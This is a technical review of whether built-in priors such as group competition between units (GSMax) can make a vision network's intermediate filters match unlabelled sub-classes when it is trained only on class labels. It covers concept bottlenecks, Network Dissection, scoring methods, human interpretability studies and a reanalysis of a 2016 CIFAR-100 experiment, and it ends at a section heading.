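# Can priors on hierarchical structure align a network's intermediate filters with concepts when only class labels are given?

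## The question and the ideas needed to state it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. The labels specify the correct answer but not what the network's intermediate steps should compute, and many of those steps usually don't match anything people have a word for. Researchers who want to check how a network reaches its answers would like one step to detect fins, for example, and another to detect dolphins. They could label the fins and dolphins in the training pictures, but that takes a lot of work. An alternative is to build into the network an assumption about how concepts fit together, then train it using only labels for whole pictures.

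CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs distributed by Alex Krizhevsky, illustrates the idea. It has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test pictures. Every picture has a fine label, which names its class, such as "trout", and a coarse label, which names one of 20 super-classes of five classes each. For example, the fish super-class contains aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout, and the aquatic mammals super-class contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. A network trained on only the coarse labels receives 2,500 pictures labeled "aquatic mammals", and nothing tells it which 500 of them show dolphins. Will any single part of the trained network respond specifically to dolphins? If not, could the right assumption produce one that does?

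### How a label reaches a filter

In a convolutional network, a standard design for pictures, a filter in the first layer is a small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, with a separate weight for each of the three colours. The network slides the grid across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum; a common choice sets negative values to zero. The result is a map of where the pattern occurs.

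Each filter in a layer produces a map, and all of these maps are the input to the next layer. A filter in the next layer spans all the maps at once, so it can respond to a combination of edges, and a filter higher up can respond to a combination of those combinations. Layer l computes xₗ = η(Wₗ xₗ₋₁), where Wₗ holds the weights and η is the activation function. "Filter" and "unit" both mean one channel of a layer, which gives one activation, or one map of activations, per picture. The last layer of the example has 20 units, and a final step turns their scores into 20 probabilities.

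The coarse label is used only at this point. It is an example of a top label, which is the class label that trains the output layer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct super-class. Its derivative with respect to the score of output unit k is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the network's probability for super-class k and yₖ is the target, which is 1 for the correct super-class and 0 for the rest. Training passes these 20 numbers backwards through the layers by the chain rule and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This gradient is the only information about the label that reaches an intermediate filter.

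A dolphin picture and a beaver picture therefore have the same training target. Any distinction the network makes between the two animals has to come from the pixels and from what helps it tell the 20 super-classes apart. A dolphin filter would help, since dolphins look little like beavers and the network must classify both correctly. But a filter for smooth grey shapes in blue water would also help, even though it would fire on whales and some sharks too. Half a dozen filters that each carry a fraction of the evidence for dolphins would help as well. The loss is the same in all these cases if the network predicts the super-classes equally well.

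A prior is an assumption, in the architecture, the activation function or the loss, that favours some of these solutions over others without labelling any example. Convolution, for example, applies the same weights at every position, which assumes that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. This report concerns priors that would favour alignment, a match between the activation of one filter and the presence of one human concept. Alignment is stricter than decodability, which requires only that a classifier or a clustering method can read the concept from a whole layer. A concept may be decodable even when no single filter in the layer matches it.

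### Kinds and parts

"Hierarchy" can refer to two relations: being a kind of something, as a dolphin is a kind of aquatic mammal, and being a part of something, as a fin is part of a dolphin. People draw both as trees, and papers often use the word for both without distinguishing them. Kinds within a category exclude each other, so an aquatic mammal in CIFAR-100 is only one of beaver, dolphin, otter, seal or whale. A dolphin's parts occur together, with the fin, tail and snout each in its own place. Different categories can also share parts. Sharks have fins too, although they are in the fish category in CIFAR-100.

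So a prior may suit one relation and harm the other. A prior that makes five filters compete, so that only one can fire on a given picture, suits the five kinds of fish. It fails for parts, because a filter for fins would keep a filter for tails from firing on the same picture. A prior that confines each filter to one small region of the picture suits fins but helps little with trout, since being a trout is a property of the whole fish. "Sub-concept" covers both a hidden kind (a sub-class) and a hidden part, but success with one is no evidence about the other. CIFAR-100 can only test kinds, because it has no labels for parts such as fins.

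### The hypothesis of 2016

In *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, Li, Jia and Wang (2016) started by defining a concept as a cluster of images containing a prototype and its variations, such as an apple and the views of it from other angles. Formally, the variations come from a symmetry group, a set of transformations that can be chained and undone. If t is the prototype and G the group, the concept is the orbit of t, the set of all images gt with g in G. For example, if t is a short edge and G consists of quarter turns, the orbit is that edge in each orientation the turns produce.

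The definition is exact for rotations and shifts but quickly becomes looser for other transformations. Li and colleagues conceded that turning a face requires knowing what its other side looks like, which no formula for rotation supplies. No one has a transformation that turns a trout into a shark either, so for the fish in CIFAR-100 the orbit is an analogy.

It does explain how a unit could come to stand for a concept. Suppose one layer has a filter for each variation gt, and a unit in the next layer takes the largest of their responses, max ⟨x, gt⟩ over all g in G, where ⟨x, gt⟩ measures how well the input x matches that variation. The unit then fires whichever variation is present. The step can repeat, because a variation is itself a concept with its own variations. Li and colleagues give the example of aquatic animals, a concept that has fishes and seals as variations. In the CIFAR-100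 network, a top unit for fish, the only unit in this example with a label, would take the maximum over five units below it, ideally one each for aquarium fish, flatfish, ray, shark and trout.

In this picture, a label ties one top unit to one image, and enough labels tie the unit to a whole cluster. Li and colleagues therefore described supervised labels as themselves a prior, one that works "sample by sample", and asked whether a more general principle could tie units to clusters without going through the images one at a time. This is a loose use of "prior", since a prior ordinarily labels nothing, but the point is sound. Labels and assumptions both supply information that the pixels leave out, and more of one may make up for less of the other.

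The hypothesis is that "with proper priors to regulate learning", a network given labels only at its top layer will associate its intermediate filters with variations of a concept that people already know. An experiment on CIFAR-100 with super-class labels tested one such prior, competition between neurons in a group, and found that neurons matched sub-classes well above chance.

Because the hypothesis is about "proper" priors, no single experiment can refute it. If one prior fails, another may still be the proper one. A prior can also carry a good deal of human knowledge without labelling any images. For example, telling a network that there are exactly five kinds of fish gives it a large hint, even if no image is labelled as a trout.

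### Labelling the concepts instead

The direct alternative is to train on concept labels, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does. They resized one layer of a network to have one unit per concept, added a loss that pulled each unit towards the human annotation of its concept, and made the final prediction depend on those units alone. The two halves of the network can be trained independently, in sequence, or jointly with a weight that balances concept accuracy against label accuracy. On CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint version misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got 3.1% of the attributes wrong. Linear classifiers trained to read the same attributes from the ordinary network's activations got 9.3% wrong. A user can also correct a unit by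 hand and see how the prediction changes. For CIFAR-100, the same method would need a layer of 100 named units and all the fine labels, which would be unnecessary if the hypothesis is correct.

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces a method that doesn't need concept labels in the main dataset. The method first whitens a layer by centring the activations and transforming them so that the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any rotation of a whitened layer is still whitened, so the method can choose the rotation that puts example images of concept j as high as possible on axis j. Chen and colleagues cropped their example images from a separate dataset, MS COCO, which has outlines of everyday objects. Accuracy on a scene-recognition task stayed within one percentage point of the original networks, and the average similarity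 between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05, making the concepts nearly perpendicular. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adds constraints that keep parent and child concepts related, for 21 labelled concepts.

A concept label applied at the wrong depth still produces an axis named after the concept, but the axis doesn't match it. With the module at the sixteenth layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis were airplanes. With the module at the second layer, they were white or grey objects on a blue background.

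### How far labels can reach

Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of concept whitening, argued with colleagues in 2021 that labelling cannot cover a whole network. In supervised disentanglement, people choose the concepts in advance, and Rudin and her colleagues want all of a layer's information about each concept to pass through that concept's own neuron. Existing methods achieved this for some neurons in one layer and left the others free to carry the remaining information. A layer of 500 neurons would need example images for 500 concepts, and no comprehensive list of human concepts exists for all the layers together. Even with such a list, someone would have to arrange thousands of concepts into a hierarchy by hand, with colours and textures in early layers and objects in late ones, which is close to impossible.

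They pose unsupervised disentanglement as a separate challenge, for cases where the concepts are too many to label or not yet known. In materials science, for instance, the geometric patterns that govern a material's behaviour often have no names. Ordinary photographs pose a milder version of the problem, since annotators label the objects a task needs but not the lighting or the style of the furniture.

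Machines have since taken over much of the labelling, which weakens the argument based on the number of concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a bottleneck of more than 33,000 concepts. A separate annotation system compiled the concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The model's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. But all the concepts are in one module just before the output, alongside further channels for whatever the list leaves out, and the layers below are not labelled with concepts.

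Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, addressed the placement problem. They used a table of classes and attributes to compute a lattice, in which each node pairs a set of classes with all the attributes those classes share. For example, dog, cat and tiger share "animal" and "vertebrate", but only cat and tiger share "feline". They then measured how thoroughly each block of the network mixes the classes, and used this to assign general attributes to early blocks and specific ones to late blocks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, accuracy rose from 88.3% for a plain bottleneck to 91.9%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 76.6% to 79.5%, but a variant with all the attribute layers at the end of the network reached 82.4%, so the gain there did not come from placement. Placement did improve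 how cleanly the blocks grouped the classes. The lattice automates the hierarchy that Rudin and colleagues thought impossible to write by hand, but it still needs attributes for every class, which a language model supplied for both datasets. It also ranks kinds such as "feline" and parts such as "whiskers" on a single scale, by how many classes share them.

The labelled units may not mean what their names suggest. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts of a bottleneck with random strings of letters and still got over 85% on the ImageNet subset. This can happen because, when the steps into and out of the concept layer are both linear, they multiply into one linear map and the concepts drop out of the calculation. Labels can also come from vision-language models, which score how well a phrase fits a picture. According to *Concepts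 Worth Having* (2026), these labels can yield substantially worse concepts than human annotation does, although bottlenecks with no concept supervision can end up completely misaligned.

Human labels also have problems. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the bird data, where researchers usually give every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Classifiers that received the true per-photograph attributes named the species correctly in about 37% of cases, while bottleneck models commonly report over 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37% is not a strict ceiling, but much of the extra accuracy came from outside the relevant part of the picture. When the researchers restricted each concept score to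 a small patch, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, and even then the supposed wing and tail units often responded to the head.

One compromise is to label only the coarse concepts and search for the finer ones. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does this by concept splitting, which looks for sub-concepts within the activations that a trained model produces for one labelled concept. One variant sorts those activations into mutually exclusive clusters, which suits kinds better than parts. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, extended the search by a level, to reach "apple" and then "red apple" in synthetic kitchen scenes. They scored each match by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random picture with the concept gets a higher score than a random picture without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The averages were 0.80 for sub-concepts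 and 0.79 one level down. These are somewhat inflated, because a discovered concept counted only if it matched a known one at better than 0.7. The method also needs labels for the coarse concepts and a second tool to find the finer ones in the trained model, whereas Li and colleagues had asked for single filters that match concepts after training on class labels alone.

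## How a match between a filter and a concept is measured

A filter that fires on every dolphin and on half the whales is a good dolphin filter by some tests and a poor one by others. Claims about the hypothesis therefore depend on how researchers score a match. All the scores below use human annotations or judgements, but only to examine a network after training, so they are consistent with training on top labels alone.

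### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored each filter as if its activation map were an attempt to outline a concept. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes, with most of its pictures annotated pixel by pixel. The procedure for one filter runs as follows:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture.
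2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture by interpolation, and keep the region above the threshold.
3. Compare that region with the labelled region of each concept by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Both counts are totals over the whole dataset.
4. Call the filter a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest IoU.

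The score of a layer is the number of different concepts that its filters detect, so ten dog filters count once.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 pictures of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in all. The filter's region covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels. Annotators have marked fins on 80,000 pixels, and 30,000 of those lie inside the filter's region. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 30,000 = 100,000 pixels, so the IoU for fins is 0.30. Annotators have also marked wings on 40,000 pixels, and 5,000 of those lie inside the region. The union is 85,000 pixels, so the IoU for wings is about 0.06. Both concepts pass the threshold, and the filter counts as a fin detector because the IoU for fins is higher.

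A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If nobody had labelled fins, the same filter would have counted as a wing detector, although 90% of its region lies outside the wings. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The fixed 0.5% also works against broad concepts. If animals covered 20% of all pixels, a filter whose entire region lay on animals would reach an IoU of only 0.5/20 = 0.025 and would fail. A filter for something that Broden doesn't list can't score well.

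Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after training it on photographs labelled by scene (such as kitchen or coast). Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth and last convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of descriptions written by people for the same two layers. The automatic labels are therefore most reliable in high layers, where sub-concepts such as dolphins and fins should appear.

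The same check gives a baseline for the hypothesis. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the work, broke down the human descriptions of that last layer. Of its 256 units, 194 were interpretable, and 114 of these responded to objects and 16 to parts of objects. The training labels named only scenes. An ordinary network, with no special prior for hierarchy, had therefore developed filters for many things that its labels left out, and a proposed prior has to improve on that. (Part-interpretability scores, which some later work reports, apply the overlap test to object parts alone.)

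### Naming units by the pictures they win

CIFAR-100 has labels for whole pictures but no outlines, so it needs a different kind of test. A common method assigns each picture to the unit that responds to it most strongly, then names the units after sub-classes based on the pictures they receive. Under free assignment, each unit is named after the sub-class it receives most often, even if another unit has the same name. One-to-one assignment requires a different sub-class for each unit, and an algorithm picks the pairing that labels the most pictures correctly. Li and colleagues used free assignment within each super-class in their 2016 experiment.

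Either method can find matches where there are none. Imagine five units that know nothing about fish and ten test pictures of each of the five kinds, so that every picture goes to a unit at random. The counts might look like this:

| | Aquarium fish | Flatfish | Ray | Shark | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
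| Unit 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Free assignment names the units aquarium fish, shark, shark, flatfish and ray. It counts 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 19 of the 50 pictures as correct, or 38%, when guessing would get 20%. The score is inflated because the names are chosen to fit the same pictures used for scoring. One-to-one assignment changes unit 3's name to trout and gets 17 pictures right, or 34%, so it reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. Naming the units on one set of pictures and scoring them on another does remove it, and both methods would then average 20% for these units.

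More pictures also lower the score that random units get under free assignment. With 100 test pictures per sub-class, as in CIFAR-100, that score would be about 25%. More units raise it, and a layer with a separate unit for every picture would score 100%.

Free assignment has a second fault, which new pictures don't fix. In the table, two units stand for sharks and none stands for trout, but the total doesn't show this. One-to-one assignment does show it, but can be too strict. If one unit fired only on sharks seen from the side and another only on sharks seen head-on, both would be informative, but only one would get credit.

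### Rotating the axes

Even if the score is sound, single filters may not be the right thing to measure. A layer with 256 filters describes each position in a picture by 256 numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per filter. Concepts may lie along most directions in that space, and the filters' axes may be no better than any others, as earlier researchers had reported.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the output x of the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, so that each unit of the new output Qx mixed all 256 old ones. The next layer can apply the inverse rotation, so the network can still classify every picture as before. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew as the axes turned further.

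Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated features. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

The labels can't fully explain why single filters are special, because the training loss can be just as low after a rotation. Something else in the network or its training must favour the original axes. One candidate is the activation function, which acts on each filter separately and so treats those axes differently from all others. Zhou and colleagues also found far fewer detectors when they added batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's activations during training. They suspected that batch normalisation lets the axes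 rotate more easily as the network learns. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, because design choices that barely affect accuracy can change what single filters represent.

However, the comparison was with random directions, and other directions may be better than the filters. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components.

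### Alignment and decodability

The rotation also reduces alignment without affecting linear decodability. A linear classifier reads a concept from a layer by taking a weighted sum of the activations, w · x. After a rotation Q, the weights Qw give the same sum, since Qw · Qx = w · x. Every concept that a linear classifier could read before the rotation is still readable, even though most of the single-filter detectors are gone. Being able to decode dolphins from a layer therefore does not show that the layer has a dolphin filter.

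In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) looked for broad concepts such as "mammal" in networks trained on the 1,000 narrow labels of ImageNet, such as "husky" and "Persian cat". They located the positions in a layer that most influence the network's output for a concept, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations there from those of other concepts and the background. They measured how much each neuron contributes to a concept by its Shapley value, here the average difference the neuron makes to the classifier when it joins randomly chosen sets of other neurons.

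In VGG-19, a 19-layer network, the mammal classifier had an F1 score of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in a late one. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of mammals found, and a perfect score is 1. But the neurons the classifier relied on were not specific to mammals. Neuron 445 contributed more than any other neuron to each of "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

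Networks also differed in how many neurons carried information about a concept. Wang and colleagues used an "animal" classifier to draw boxes around birds, and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded 50%. In VGG-16, the top 10% of a layer's neurons gave slightly better results than the top 80% (66.6% of boxes correct against 64.8%). In ResNet-50, a later design, the top 10% gave 60.2% and the top 80% gave 80.2%, which suggests that much of the information about animals lay outside the top 10%.

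HINT also works in the easier direction, from narrow labels to broader concepts. If a picture is labeled "husky", it must show a mammal. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method isn't effective for concepts below the level of the training labels. For example, the label "aquatic mammal" isn't enough to determine whether a picture shows a dolphin.

### Do composite concepts use their constituents?

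A hierarchy also implies that a network first recognises the fin and the tail, then uses them to recognise the dolphin. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks follow this order, using drawings whose structure they controlled. Each of 18 classes combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of stroke. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They examined five networks, three pretrained on other images and two trained from scratch on the 18 class labels.

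Linear classifiers could decode the constituents. A classifier that had learned "horizontal" from one class could recognise it in unseen combinations with about 75% accuracy, and it did better after training on more classes. Lovering and Pavlick could also erase a constituent by collapsing the direction in the activations that best separated it. After they erased layout, classifiers could no longer detect it reliably but could mostly still detect shape and stroke.

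The next test was causal. If a network identifies a dax by its layout, shape and stroke, then erasing layout should reduce its accuracy to chance, 33%, on classes that differ only in layout. All five networks stayed far above chance, so their class predictions evidently drew on information other than the erased direction. A network may represent "dax" as a pattern of its own, separate from "horizontal" and "oval". Or the erasure may have been incomplete, since it removed only the most prominent linear direction. Repeating the erasure damaged every concept at once.

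Lovering and Pavlick then looked for the composition between layers. Constituents became readable in earlier layers than the classes they form, and at most layers the accuracy for classes was close to what the accuracies for constituents would predict. But the classifiers often disagreed on individual pictures. When the constituent classifiers mistook an oval for a rectangle, the class classifier at the same layer often made a different mistake, and for most networks the two agreed well only near the final layer. The fact that constituents become readable first fits a hierarchy, but it would also occur if classes were just harder to recognise than ovals. Similarly, a filter could match fins perfectly yet play no part in recognising dolphins, and neither IoU nor an assignment score would reveal this.

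### Asking people

Tests with human participants don't need a list of concepts. In the standard version, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chooses which of two new pictures activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. People chose correctly about 80% of the time, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets raised the figure. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier.

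The 80% accuracy applies to the easiest case, where the two new pictures come from the extremes of the unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues took them from the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th. People could recognise what activates a unit most strongly but had not learned how it behaves otherwise. Network Dissection has a similar limitation because it ignores everything below the top 0.5% of activations.

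Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of how similar two pictures look to people. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for the same units, close to the limit set by noise in the human data. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (correlation about −0.5). A ResNet-50 showed the same trade-off during training. Its average score peaked after one pass through the training data and then declined, possibly because detectors of simple colours and shapes gave way to more complex ones. If so, training longer for accuracy won't by itself align filters with concepts.

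Participants can also succeed without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating pictures all show monkeys, they can correctly reject the new picture just because it contains a monkey. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, reduced this problem by matching the kinds of object in the two sets. They then compared single neurons with directions from dictionary learning, which re-expresses a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. In ResNet-50, participants were right 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for the learned directions; in VGG-16 the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The advantage of the learned directions grew in deeper layers. The automated score had shown no systematic difference between neurons and the directions of sparse autoencoders, another kind of dictionary learning. The two results don't directly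 conflict because the methods differ, but the human result suggests that deep layers hold clearer concepts than their single filters show.

It is hard to say from these percentages how much clearer, because people who guess don't always score 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. A score of 80% for one network may therefore reflect more understanding than 83% for another.

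Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to fire in a new picture, or described the feature in words. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders in the last layers of six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on class labels scored 86. Four networks of similar size trained on captions or unlabelled pictures scored between 71 and 80. Bau and colleagues' method had given a similar result for older networks, where training without labels produced many texture detectors but few object detectors. Class labels thus seem to help with concepts they don't name. Features confined to small regions were also easier to locate and describe, but with only six networks, this correlation can't establish that making features more local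 would make them clearer.

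## Competition between neurons in a group

In 2016, Li and colleagues tested a prior that makes units compete. They divided a layer into groups and assumed that at most one unit in a group is active for any image, hoping that each unit would learn to respond to one sub-class. Other researchers have since built competition into networks in several ways, some to find hidden sub-classes and some just to make units easier to interpret.

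### From a Boltzmann machine to GSMax

The prior starts as a Boltzmann machine, a probability model whose units are either on (1) or off (0). If v is the input to a layer and h lists the states of its units, each combination has the probability

p(h, v) = (1/Z) exp(b·h + c·v + vᵀWᵛh + hᵀWʰh).

Here b and c are constants for each unit and input, Wᵛ connects the inputs to the units, Wʰ connects the units to one another, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Li and colleagues fixed Wʰ in advance, setting it to −∞ between any two units in the same group and to 0 between units in different groups. If two units in the same group are on, the combination has a probability proportional to exp(−∞), which is zero.

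A group of n units therefore has only n + 1 possible states, with either one unit on or none. Given the input, the state with unit i on has weight exp(aᵢ), where aᵢ = bᵢ + v·wᵢ is the weighted sum that the unit would compute in any network. The state with no unit on has weight exp(0) = 1. Dividing by the total gives the probability that unit i is on:

GSMax(aᵢ) = exp(aᵢ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(aₖ)),

where the sum runs over the units in the group. GSMax is short for Group Softmax. The network uses this probability as the unit's activation, so it never has to sample from the Boltzmann machine, and ordinary gradient training works.

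In a group of three units with sums 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and with the extra 1 the total is 12.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives activations of 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.08 is the probability that no unit is on. The competition is soft, since units with smaller sums keep some activation. Dividing the sums by a temperature of 0.5 before taking exponentials sharpens the competition, changing the activations to 0.85, 0.12 and 0.02.

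The state with no unit on also allows every activation in a group to be near zero. In an ordinary softmax the activations must add up to 1, so a group for fish would have to respond to a picture of a bus. If all three sums are −5, GSMax gives each unit an activation below 0.01.

### How the label trains a group

In the experiment on sub-classes, each super-class had its own group, and its score was the largest activation in that group. For fish, the score is z = max(h₁, …, h₅), where hᵢ is the GSMax activation of unit i. The label acts on z through the derivative p − y, as in any classifier. A maximum passes this derivative only to the winning unit, but the label still affects the other units, because the winner's activation depends on their sums too. For a winner w and another unit j in its group,

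∂h_w/∂a_w = h_w(1 − h_w) and ∂h_w/∂a_j = −h_w h_j.

With the activations above, these are 0.24 for the winner and −0.14 and −0.05 for the others. If the picture shows a trout, training raises the winner's sum and lowers the other two, so the same unit will win by a larger margin on similar pictures. In the groups for other super-classes, the signs reverse and training lowers the winner's sum.

A small random lead can grow into a specialization this way, but the label doesn't require the five units to divide the fish pictures among themselves. If one unit won on all 2,500, z could be just as high as if five units won on 500 each, and the loss would be the same. Dividing them helps only when no single unit can respond to every fish and to nothing else. Each unit is a weighted sum of the features below it, so covering all the fish may be hard at first, but a deep network can learn features that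 make it easy.

The limited range of GSMax may have helped. Its activations lie between 0 and 1, and if the final softmax takes the 20 maxima without rescaling them, no super-class can have a probability above e/(e + 19), or about 12.5%. In that case, p stays far from y even on images the network classifies correctly. The training signal from the label would then keep favouring a winner over the rest of its group until the winner's activation came close to 1.

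### Edges in pairs

Li and colleagues first looked at the lowest layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network used GSMax in each layer, with groups of two filters in the first. When they plotted the first-layer filters, the two in a group tended to be at right angles to each other. A vertical edge was often grouped with a horizontal one, and a diagonal edge with the opposite diagonal. They took these pairs as possible examples of a symmetry group, which fits their definition of a concept as a prototype and its variations.

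The evidence is a picture of the filters, with no count of how many pairs fit the pattern. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Two filters discouraged from firing together do best by detecting patterns that rarely occur together, and a patch rarely contains strong vertical and horizontal edges at the same point. Ordinary networks also learn edges in many orientations, as Li and colleagues noted, so the prior's contribution was to put related edges in the same group.

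### Sub-classes under super-class labels

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 with only the 20 super-class labels. The network was WRN-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network with many filters per layer, topped by a layer of 100 units in 20 groups of five just before the output. A control network had the same architecture but no GSMax. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Small ImageNet, which has 84,321 training pictures and 3,300 test pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with 66 sub-classes under ten super-classes.

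To score a network, they assigned each test picture to the most active unit in the group for its true super-class. They then named the units by free assignment, using the same pictures as for scoring. The figures are averages over three runs, except for the published Maxout result.

| | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Super-class labels, with GSMax | 43.96% | 35.40% |
| Super-class labels, without GSMax | 22.47% | 9.83% |
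| Chance, as stated in the paper | 20.00% | 17.33% |
| AlexNet-style network, sub-class labels | 50.31% | 47.16% |
| Maxout network, sub-class labels | 61.43% | – |

The CIFAR-100 result is far above the roughly 25% that random units would get under free assignment, and its standard deviation over the three runs was under one point. GSMax evidently made single units respond to unlabelled sub-classes.

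The setup made the task a good deal easier, though. The researchers gave each super-class as many units as it had sub-classes, and every sub-class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures. The control had the same groups, so this information alone can't account for the gain. But the researchers didn't try other group sizes, such as three or eight units for fish, and someone who doesn't know the sub-classes would usually have to guess the number. The matching units were also in the layer directly below the output, where the maximum already joined them to the right super-class, so the experiment doesn't test whether competition would produce sub-concepts halfway down the network.

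Li and colleagues wrote that the result approached fully supervised learning, but they were comparing it with AlexNet, a much weaker network than the WRN-28-10 they trained on super-classes. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) had already reported results for WRN-28-10 trained on the fine labels of CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 79.5% with the same kind of preprocessing and 80.75% with simpler preprocessing. GSMax is therefore about 35 points below supervised training of the same network, and only about 6 points below AlexNet.

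### A score below the minimum

The control's 9.83% on Small ImageNet can't be right if the scoring worked as the paper describes. If a super-class has s sub-classes and a unit in its group receives L test pictures, the most common sub-class among those pictures accounts for at least L/s of them, since s sub-classes can't all fall below the average. Across all the units in the group, at least 1/s of the super-class's pictures must therefore count as correct.

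The 3,300 test pictures include 50 per sub-class, so a super-class with s sub-classes has 50s pictures, of which at least 50 must be correct. Across the ten super-classes, the minimum is therefore 500 out of 3,300, or 15.2%. Even a network in which one unit per group won every picture would reach this minimum. One-to-one assignment wouldn't lower it, because the average accuracy within a super-class over all possible pairings of units and sub-classes is already 1/s.

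The most likely explanation is that pictures assigned to the wrong super-class also counted as errors, though this is an inference. If so, a network that chose the right super-class for 65% of the pictures but didn't distinguish between sub-classes would score 0.65 × 15.2%, or 9.8%. The paper doesn't report super-class accuracy, so readers can't check this explanation.

If the explanation is right, the GSMax figures would understate how well the units sort the pictures whose super-class the network got right. The gap of almost 26 points on Small ImageNet would also partly reflect how well the two networks recognised super-classes, which has nothing to do with sub-concepts.

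The stated chance level is also slightly off. Li and colleagues averaged 1/s over the ten super-classes, which gives a super-class with few sub-classes as much weight as one with many. Weighting by the number of pictures again gives a chance level of 500/3,300, or 15.2%. Free assignment would raise this to about 22% for random units if the super-classes were equal in size. The GSMax network's 35.40% is still well above that, so the finding holds, but the size of the effect is less certain.

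### Units that never win

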